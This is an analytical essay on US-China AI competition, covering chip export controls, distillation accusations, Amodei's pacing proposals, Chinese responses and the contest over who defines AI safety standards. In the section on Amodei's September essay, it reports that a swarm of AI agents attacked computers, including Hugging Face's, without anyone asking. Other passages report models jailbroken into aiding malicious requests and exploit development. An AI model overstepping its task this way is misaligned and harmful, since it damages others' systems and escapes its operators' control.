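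Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who suspects Anthropic of protecting its market, connects the controls with safety in an April 2026 article in the South China Morning Post (*US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*). She writes that Washington used to worry mostly about ethical risks and harm from algorithms, but has since turned to strategic competition. Washington still talks about safety, but in her view that talk is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". She thinks that slowing competitors has become almost as important to Washington as leading them, perhaps because the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.

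Xiao fears that the leading companies will decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms, and that poorer countries will have to accept rules written by others, though she doesn't call the safety concerns fake. This is mainly the lock-in claim. Her chronology, in which Washington started with safety and then drifted into competition with China, is less convincing. Sullivan set the goal of the largest possible lead in 2022, a year before the United States had an AI safety institute and when the American lead looked more comfortable. Washington pursued both safety and competition, and the competition had the stronger rules from the beginning.

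Beijing also restricts technology on security grounds. In April 2026 its foreign investment reviewers ordered Meta to abandon its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had already moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) reports that the reviewers cited only "laws and regulations". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each government wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it (ABC News). American controls can still be unfair to China, but Beijing's objection to stretching the concept of national security would be stronger if it defined its own security more narrowly.

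### The argument from safety

Researchers outside government made most of the safety arguments for the controls. In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that chips are easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The paper is about governing AI in general, and a government could also use these features to enforce an agreement that China had signed.

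*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, defends the controls more directly. It argues that the danger grows as powerful AI spreads, and that export controls slow the spread. The essay is a reply to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label damages safety work in China. She described American researchers who assumed that a Chinese colleague would support the controls, or even help with research on them.

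The paper concedes a good deal to Qian. Export controls create winners and losers, so people who agree that only a few should hold powerful AI may still disagree about who those few should be. The policy's supporters also include people who care mainly about beating China and others who want to protect American business. A Chinese official can therefore quote a China hawk accurately and still misjudge the motives of a safety researcher who lobbies for the same rule.

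The two sides also disagree about how much the controls harm cooperation. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* predicts some damage but argues that the government can restrict chips while independent groups work with Chinese labs. It compares this to nuclear policy, where countries try to stop the bomb from spreading but still share advice on reactor safety. Chinese readers who remember 1963 may not find the comparison reassuring. The paper also suggests a compromise: Washington would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. The remote-access rule of November 2026 went in the opposite direction.

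Other defenders say the controls give American labs more time to test their models. If the labs are a year ahead, they can spend six months testing a model and still release it first, but with a one-month lead they can't. Amodei relies on this argument in the plan that angered Beijing. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the extra time helps only if someone spends it on safety. The day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News). He was treating the lead as a way to win, though American companies could still use it to test more carefully.

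### Telling the motives apart

The dispute is hard to settle by watching what Washington does, because a government that feared AI and one that wanted to stay ahead would both block sales of the chips, close loopholes and chase smugglers. The cost to Nvidia shows that Washington was willing to give up revenue, but it might have done so for either reason.

The reversals are more informative. If officials had restricted the H20 because Chinese AI was too dangerous, it would have been odd to lift the restriction in exchange for magnets, or to allow sales of the much better H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff. Sun says the H200 arrangement treats export controls as a "pricing mechanism", which seems fair. But the arrangement also counts against the strongest form of the Chinese view, because a government determined to hold China back as far as possible would not have offered the H200 to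 ten of China's biggest technology companies. In 2025 and early 2026, at least, trade and revenue seem to have mattered more than either safety or containment.

The American rules that remain mostly restrict foreigners. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the controls on model weights were dropped later. The November rule requires companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China, to get a licence for advanced chips. Buyers there with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption if the seller reports the transaction. BIS presumably trusts American companies more to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. But a model trained in Malaysia is no less likely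 to escape human control if an American company trains it, so the rule would be selective as a safety measure.

The threshold for remote access is weak evidence that the rule was written with competition in mind. At typical efficiency, 760 H200s running all year would perform about 10^25 operations, and they would need about ten years to train a model of the size that Biden's order covered. The rule therefore covers data centres far too small for frontier training by that standard. But a safety-minded official could answer that a Chinese company might rent computing power from ten such data centres and combine it.

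The conditions on the H200 licences support the same conclusion. They cover who buys the chips, how many and for what purpose, but not how carefully the buyer tests its models, so a Chinese lab can't earn better access by being safer. Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute (ABC News).

### Distillation

In September 2026, a few days before Amodei's essay, the argument spread from chips to models. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions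 of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many of the requests went through "transfer stations", resellers that helped the companies get round American bans on users in China.

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the deception and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Their summary describes the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is not a safety argument. They also advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make the copying less useful.

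China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation (ABC News). This is a version of the selective-use claim. Xiao made the same point in April, writing that American companies had used similar methods on one another. The ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly" is closer to the lock-in claim. Together, the chip rules and the campaign against distillation leave a Chinese lab with fewer ways to catch up, because it can't freely buy the best chips or openly buy access to some of the best models.

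Part of the advisory is careless. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, and R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't clear the six companies, but the ministry can cite it when disputing the advisory.

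Xiao reports that some American officials and companies also argue against distillation on safety grounds, saying that others could misuse the copied models for cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes. A copy can pick up a model's abilities without the safeguards its maker added. The same concern would apply to an American company that copied a model carelessly, but the agencies' advisory is about companies based in China.

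### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that agreed to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. Their declaration doesn't name China, but the members want to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off. China refines most of the world's rare earths and had restricted exports of them twice in 2025, so America's partners had their own reasons to sign.

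Pax Silica is about economic security and makes no appeal to AI safety, so it isn't an example of safety used as a pretext. It matters to the Chinese suspicion because a ban on chip sales works only if the other countries in the supply chain cooperate, and a group of those countries makes cooperation easier. Joining doesn't earn a country much trust, though. Less than a year after Singapore signed, BIS put it on the list of five countries from which chips might leak to China.

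### Self-reliance

The main practical objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chips. Sun describes a loop in which Chinese companies respond to a shortage of foreign chips by turning to domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on others, and Hangzhou has a similar gap. Companies adapt their software to the cheaper chips and come to depend on state subsidies. They then use various methods, including copying American models, to reach the performance that earns more support. Washington responds to the copying with tighter controls, which restart the loop.

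Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, also said the controls had stimulated China's chip industry. The Chinese analysts quoted by Tao likewise expect tighter controls to speed up the move to domestic chips, but they also expect them to hurt access to advanced computing somewhat.

Sun acknowledges that the objection has limits. The loop works only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models, and the controls have raised Chinese costs and preserved part of the American lead. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national fund for it in 2014. The pile of H200s in Hong Kong suggests that this drive no longer depends on American refusals to sell. Beijing kept most of the chips out even though Washington offered them and Chinese companies wanted them. If Sun is right that the controls strengthened China's policy, loosening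 them now may not undo that effect.

Chinese self-reliance in chips is a bigger problem for people who support the controls on safety grounds than for those who only want a lead, because even a temporary lead is worth something to a competitor. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues thought chips were useful for governing AI because so few companies could make them. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, Washington will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by refusing to sell, and any limit on how much compute Chinese labs use will need Beijing's consent.

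## Western AI company leaders and the call for a democratic lead

American officials defended the chip controls mostly on military grounds. The heads of two American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, added the argument that AI could be catastrophic but somebody will build it, so a democracy should build it first. Chinese critics find their strongest evidence in the two men's essays, because the same author warns of a danger to everyone and asks for limits on China.

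### The case for a lead, 2024–25

In July 2024 Altman published an article in The Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?" He wrote that there were only two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to tighten and extend their power. He wanted American companies to protect their models better against theft, and he called for more data centres and power plants, clearer export rules and new international bodies to set safety norms. He added that setting those norms would mean talking with China. He had been warmer a year earlier, when he told a Beijing conference by video that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute to AI safety. Two weeks before the article came out, OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models.

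Amodei went further that October in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries decided they would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese Communist Party has studied that collapse for three decades to avoid repeating it.

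In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the American writer Corr (2025) welcomed Amodei's plan as a strategy in which a lead in AI would first secure peace with the autocracies and then break their censorship, until the Chinese people pushed through democratic reforms. Corr states this aim of political change in China openly, so readers in Beijing don't have to infer it.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, because the model was cheap and came close to the best American ones. Amodei answered within days that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important", a phrase ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. He expected the strongest models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, it would match the United States and might put more of its effort into military uses.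 Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead, perhaps only for a while, though a short lead might become lasting because AI was starting to help build better AI. Amodei said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but a ban on chips restricts civilian and military uses alike.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or in other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operated. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such customers to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use its model, Claude, for military purposes or to train competing models through distillation. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This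 suggests that its security concerns were sincere, although keeping Claude away from competitors also helps its business.

The ban and the language around it put off some people Anthropic needed. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind and wrote that Anthropic's anti-China statements made up about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving. He thought most of his former colleagues would also disagree with the statements.

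Anthropic had meanwhile hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House while it was writing the chip controls. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) said China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute but "meaningfully lags only on compute". He said American military and economic leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier. His testimony comes close to Liu Shaoshan's description of an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which Liu meant as a criticism.

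### 2026: widening the lead

Amodei's next essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", appeared in January 2026, and some Chinese readers responded sympathetically. Semafor summarised its advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, partly through chip controls on China. Amodei named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He listed AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. He also thought a substantial slowdown was not feasible, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise.

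Anthropic published its fullest statement on China, *2028* (2026), in May, the month of the Beijing summit. *2028* describes two futures. In one, Washington has tightened the chip controls and stopped distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither and Chinese labs have caught up. Anthropic thought acting now might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Chinese critics object that Western proposals lock in an American lead, and Anthropic used the same verb for its own goal.

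Anthropic also gave safety reasons, repeating the argument that a lead leaves time for testing and warning that governments in a close race might hesitate to regulate. It considered Chinese labs careless too. As of 2025, only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That model was about a year old by then, and the testers weren't neutral, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Even so, fewer chips would make a Chinese model harder to misuse only by making it weaker.

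In the paper, Anthropic also voiced a similar suspicion of China. It noted that the main voices there calling the export controls futile were officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". It offered no more proof of this than the Global Times usually offers for its claims about Anthropic. The paper also quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The analyst thought China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic took this as a reason to hurry, though a Chinese official could take it as a reason to fear American AI.

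By July, Anthropic was again asking for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown he had ruled out in January, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents working on a test had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet.

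He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 premature, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. Now he believed that even one or two extra years, if companies used them to make models safer, would greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models, but more slowly, with outsiders confirming that they had made each one safe. His plan had three steps:

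1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that everyone complies.

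Amodei said the steps didn't have to come strictly in this order. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea of slowing down or accepting oversight.

The plan also included the limits on China that caused the row. Stan reported that Amodei asked Washington to continue withholding powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and the rental of foreign data centres. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights. Global Times quoted his prediction that together these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, when he thought AI would matter most to geopolitics.

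Amodei set conditions on any deal with Beijing. He argued that if the United States held back its own AI because it believed China would do the same, and China didn't, China could gain a geopolitical advantage. He said an agreement would therefore need strict verification, and that for the near future global pacing should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, reported these conditions accurately. Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News. Radio France Internationale reported that he compared talks with China to the strategic arms limitation talks of the Cold War, so he brought up the Cold War before his Chinese critics did.

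### The replies from China

The Chinese government said much less about the essay than foreign coverage suggested. Stan presented a commerce ministry remark about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry had made it on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American security agencies' charges about distillation. The ministry also said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It did allege a pretext, then, but it was referring to a trade complaint and not to Amodei's essay.

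The main official response is therefore Guo Jiakun's answer to a journalist at the foreign ministry on 14 September. He warned against fearmongering and said that all parties should jointly promote AI that is open, inclusive and good for everyone (Chen). He didn't discuss any of Amodei's proposals.

State media and commentators were much harsher, but few denied the danger. The Huanqiu commentary called the essay a Cold War script, objected that Amodei wanted to cut China off before negotiating a joint slowdown, and linked his plan to Pax Silica (Beijing Daily). It also argued that a slowdown can't make the world safer if it leaves out one of the world's biggest suppliers of AI.

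Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, gave the most careful version of the accusation. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to turn the frontier AI slowdown into a cage for China's AI"), Hu (2026) said he respected the people in technology who took Amodei's proposal at face value. He believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk but also wanted to build a cage for Chinese AI, and he stressed that Amodei had said so openly.

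As evidence for the risk, Hu said that nearly everyone he knew who used OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, ran it on a separate computer so that it couldn't get at their bank passwords. He thought American companies had a second problem because Chinese models were only three to six months behind, far cheaper and already in use across the economy. In his view, a slowdown that held back China would solve both problems. Although he had argued that the risk was real, he ended by calling Amodei obsessed with geopolitics and full of dark thoughts unfit for a scientist.

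Guancha's article mocked American technologists for fearing being overtaken as much as they feared losing control of AI. Xin Qiang criticized Washington more than Amodei. He complained that containing China was crowding out "safety, governance and long-term risks", which makes sense as a complaint only if those risks are real (Chen).

Trade and industry analysts came closest to dismissing the danger. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative for capital" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). He thought companies that had spent huge sums without getting far enough ahead needed a face-saving excuse. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected no company to slow down, because each wanted the others to do it. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term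 reasons to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, but that people should take the long-term risks seriously (Global Times).

So the usual Chinese objection was to the terms. Even Li, the most dismissive critic, addressed the companies' reasons for raising the alarm and didn't try to show that a swarm of agents can't do what Amodei feared.

### Which charges hold up

Critics are right that Amodei proposed to contain China's AI industry, but he did so openly. The Huanqiu commentary claimed to reveal a "true purpose" behind the talk of safety, which Amodei had stated in his essay along with an estimate of how many years the plan would take to work. Hu read the essay better. The pretext claim also requires the safety concern to be fake, and Amodei's history is evidence against that. He was publishing research on AI accidents in 2016, when Anthropic didn't exist and no Chinese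 lab threatened his income.

The charge that Amodei wanted to shut China out of global governance is weaker. He wrote that pacing could not work worldwide without China, and the commentary itself mentioned his offer of talks. But China would probably join late. If the democracies agree on standards first, Beijing will be asked to accept rules that others have written, and it could reasonably object to that. Amodei did say that the steps could come in another order, which leaves room to fix this.

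The lock-in claim has the most support. Under Amodei's plan, China would fall further behind for three to five years. He had also argued in the DeepSeek essay that a temporary lead might become permanent once AI builds AI. If so, the gap that opens over "the next 3-5 years" might never close. It is hard to see why a Chinese government would agree to that, and some American supporters of a deal share this doubt. Salib (2026) wrote in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

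The selective-use claim is partly right. Amodei also wanted to restrict American companies, with inspectors in their offices and limits on how fast they develop AI. But those companies would slow down only as long as this didn't endanger the American lead, while Chinese companies would be short of chips however careful they were. The Huanqiu commentary was wrong to count protecting model weights as a containment measure, because any company may guard against theft, and a thief who gets the weights can remove the safeguards.

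Defenders of the plan answer that the limits on China make an American slowdown possible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Extra compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so he thinks Americans could slow down with little strategic loss. He treats failed export controls as one of the main ways this argument could go wrong. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) puts more emphasis on getting China to hold back as well.

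tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the case for acting on distillation. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of what Chinese models can do comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and distilled models. Chinese labs could use the American sources to catch up during a slowdown, and the two writers think distillation is both an important source and one of the easier ones to cut off.

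This is a good answer to the charge that Amodei added the limits on China to a safety plan for no safety reason. It is a weaker defense of his aim of widening the lead. To slow down, the United States needs a lead large enough to give some of it up, and if Parrack is right, it already has one. A wider lead would allow a longer slowdown, but Amodei's stated reason for wanting one in those years was geopolitical.

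Anthropic's other answer is that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. China did sign the nuclear test ban from a weak position, but Gallagher says it did so because the superpowers seemed to be moving toward its ideas. Amodei's essay gives Beijing no reason to think the United States is doing that now.

### American doubts about motive

Several Americans were as suspicious as the Chinese commentators, usually of Anthropic's business interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but didn't think the industry should police itself.

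The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Global Times). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI chief, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. He added that giving up some performance for reliability was good business anyway (Guancha).

Others disliked what Amodei said about China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War and noted that he had cheerfully told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China went on, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. Bauschard asked how large the lead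 would be, in which abilities, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

The Global Times and Guancha quoted some of these critics, who do support the charge of commercial motive. As Xiao Qian said, Anthropic clearly stood to gain from limits on cheap Chinese competitors. But that motive can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei was already asking for chip controls in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition an urgent worry for American labs, and in 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue from Chinese-owned customers. Sacks is also an awkward ally for Chinese critics, since the administration he had worked for wanted to beat China by developing AI faster.

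Americans have more often used warnings about China to argue against AI safety rules than for them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the full-page advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation by calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk. If safety talk were mainly a tool for containing China, one would expect the most vocal advocates of containment, such as Andreessen, to welcome it, but he did not.

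The analysts in Qi's article accounted for this by saying that both American camps want to preserve American dominance and differ only about the method. That accurately describes what Amodei, Trump and Bessent had said about the lead, but it is hard to disprove as a theory of motive, because slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as proof of it.

### Part 2

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, after the September summit between Trump and Xi had produced an incident hotline, which he welcomed in a footnote. He restated his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejected a full pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He did not answer the Chinese objection to the terms.

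Most of Part 2 concerns American companies, though. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development. He reported that since September Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. Ma Jihua had predicted that no American company would really slow down. His doubt had some basis, because in September Anthropic had committed only to letting evaluators in, which is a much smaller burden than delaying a model. A law with speed limits would properly test his prediction, and it would affect American companies first.

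## The contest over who defines AI safety

Any law of the kind Amodei proposed needs a definition of a safe model and a test for it. Many Chinese scholars think that whoever writes these gains an advantage over everyone who has to pass the test. They call this advantage *huayuquan*, or *discourse power*, meaning the ability to set the concepts and rules that others must use when they argue.

### A right or a power

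The Chinese term *huayuquan* can mean either a right to be heard or the power to make others listen, because *huayu* means speech or discourse and *quan* can be short for either of two words that sound alike, one meaning "right" and the other "power". The *Lexicon* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, shows that Chinese writers use both senses. Lu Wei, who later ran China's internet regulator, wrote in 2010 that China should ensure that every country had equal discourse power. In 2017 Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Central Party School's newspaper that China already had the right to speak and now needed the power.

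The term "discourse power" appeared in the late 1990s and at first had little to do with foreign policy. Stella Chen, in *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of party language, cites a 2000 People's Daily commentary complaining that the West's economic dominance gave its culture most of the discourse power. In 2008, the party faced fierce foreign criticism after unrest in Tibet, and more officials and scholars began to blame such criticism on China's weak discourse power. Xi took up the term in a 2013 speech that described the West as strong and China as weak. In 2021 he told the Politburo that China's discourse power should match its national strength.

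By then, Chinese officials had connected the idea with technical standards. In 2016, Wang Xiujun, then deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), told the national committee on information security standards (TC260) that "whoever sets standards has discourse power," according to DigiChina. TC260 later wrote rules for Chinese AI models. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* also describes an old grievance among Chinese officials that others had written the rules of the global internet without China.

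According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022), Chinese government scholars divide discourse power into the "power to speak", which means setting out a coherent view, and the "power to be heard", which means getting others to accept it. Standards are especially useful for gaining the power to be heard, because a company that has built its products around a standard will follow that standard whether or not it agrees with the thinking behind it.

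### From a definition to a market

A definition of safety can become a commercial advantage in four steps:

1. Someone names a risk.
2. Someone builds a test for it.
3. A government or standards body adopts the test, with a pass mark, as a standard.
4. Regulators or buyers refuse products that don't meet the standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a compliance assessment. Researchers at China Telecom cite the act in the World Internet Conference's *Cognitive Alignment · Scenario Deepening · Ecological Collaboration* (2026), where they call AI evaluation an "invisible battlefield" of technological competition. They argue that evaluation affects who holds discourse power because it turns ethical principles into measurable indicators.

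Two Tsinghua University publications and one from a state standards institute each trace developed countries' advantage to a different step in defining AI safety. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) start with the values that go into the definition. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (roughly, "Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), written for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, they argue that developed countries use "soft rules" to build their own advantage and form small circles that exclude China. Their best evidence concerns the Global Partnership on AI, a group France and Canada proposed. France's digital minister, Cédric O, told a White House official that common rules were needed if Western countries didn't want the Chinese model, which he said included using AI to control people.

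But Zhu and Su also report that the White House first resisted the partnership because it feared that cautious rules would slow the technology down. They think Washington joined later to avoid losing control of the rules. They may be right, but if the White House had planned to use AI rules to contain China, it would have been less reluctant to join.

The two scholars read American talk of "responsible" military AI in a similar way. A Pentagon official had complained that China and Russia hadn't published their procedures for making military AI safe. Zhu and Su answered that the United States writes such rules sooner because it has more advanced technology and more experience using it in combat. This explains why Washington went first, but not why China couldn't publish its own procedures.

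Gao Longxu, another writer for the Tsinghua center, was worried about the tests themselves. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (Gao, 2024) previewed the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Gao accepted that frontier models might help people make biological weapons, and he expected common tests to lower companies' costs. He also predicted that Western countries would turn their shared tests into standards for their alliance, which would act as a "technical barrier" to everyone else. He expected members of the "core circle" to share technology and countries outside it to face closer checks. Gao combined real concern about the risks with the selective-use claim, but his article was a forecast and gave no example of an excluded product.

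Wang Lijun, of the China National Institute of Standardization, deals with the third step. In *The R&D Support System for Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Wang (2026) credits American dominance in AI standards to government strategy combined with the work of large companies. An American body runs the secretariat of the main international committee on AI standards, which had published 37 standards by June 2025 and was preparing 47 more. Wang warns that companies such as Microsoft and Google can use standards to squeeze out competitors. She recommends that China take a larger part in the existing bodies and also build global institutions that it leads, to hold discourse power over standards.

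### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download the weights by the end of the month. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the renamed American safety institute), tested it at once. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the risk of hacking.

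ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better on it than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, but fell far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

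The third and fourth steps are so far only proposals. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on the legal site Just Security, lists them in its title as a policy for Chinese models, though it argues against banning those models outright. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, disagreed and said people should use excellent open models.

Which models look more dangerous depends on how the risk is defined. If the risk is a model that can write the most dangerous exploits, the leading American models pose the greater risk on this benchmark. If it is a model that helps any hacker who asks, Kimi K3 does. Both definitions are reasonable, but a standard based on the second would put China at a greater disadvantage. Chinese labs are known for releasing open weights, and Britain's institute has found open models especially hard to protect against misuse, as the China Media Project notes. American open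 models should be just as hard to protect, so a fair standard would apply to them too.

CAISI describes its work as measuring capability and security. Its reports on Chinese models also rank them against American ones. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a graph of the best American and Chinese models over time, and covers overall capabilities before safeguards. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in subjects including mathematics and software engineering, and concluded that it was the best Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. A government may want to know this, but it isn't a safety finding, and a company choosing a model could easily read it as buying advice.

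Chinese commentators are more critical of such work. Three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry with false narratives and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. Xiao's April article was more careful, asking how to keep security narratives from becoming "tools of exclusion" and warning that governments could use standards mainly to raise barriers.

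The hacking result is hard to dismiss as a narrative because anyone with the weights and enough computing power, including Moonshot's engineers, can repeat the test. An American dispute over CAISI also complicates the accusation. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the center had refused to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. He cited reports that the White House had removed two of the center's leaders and blocked it from publishing assessments of models. A government that wanted CAISI mainly to discredit Chinese AI would be unlikely to block its assessments, although the same reports make it harder to call the center independent.

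### The 2023 Initiative

The Global AI Governance Initiative was China's official answer to the exclusion it feared. Xi presented it in October 2023, nearly three years before the Kimi K3 test, at a gathering for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. International Business Times noted that Washington had announced new chip curbs the day before, though Chinese officials must have drafted most of the text earlier.

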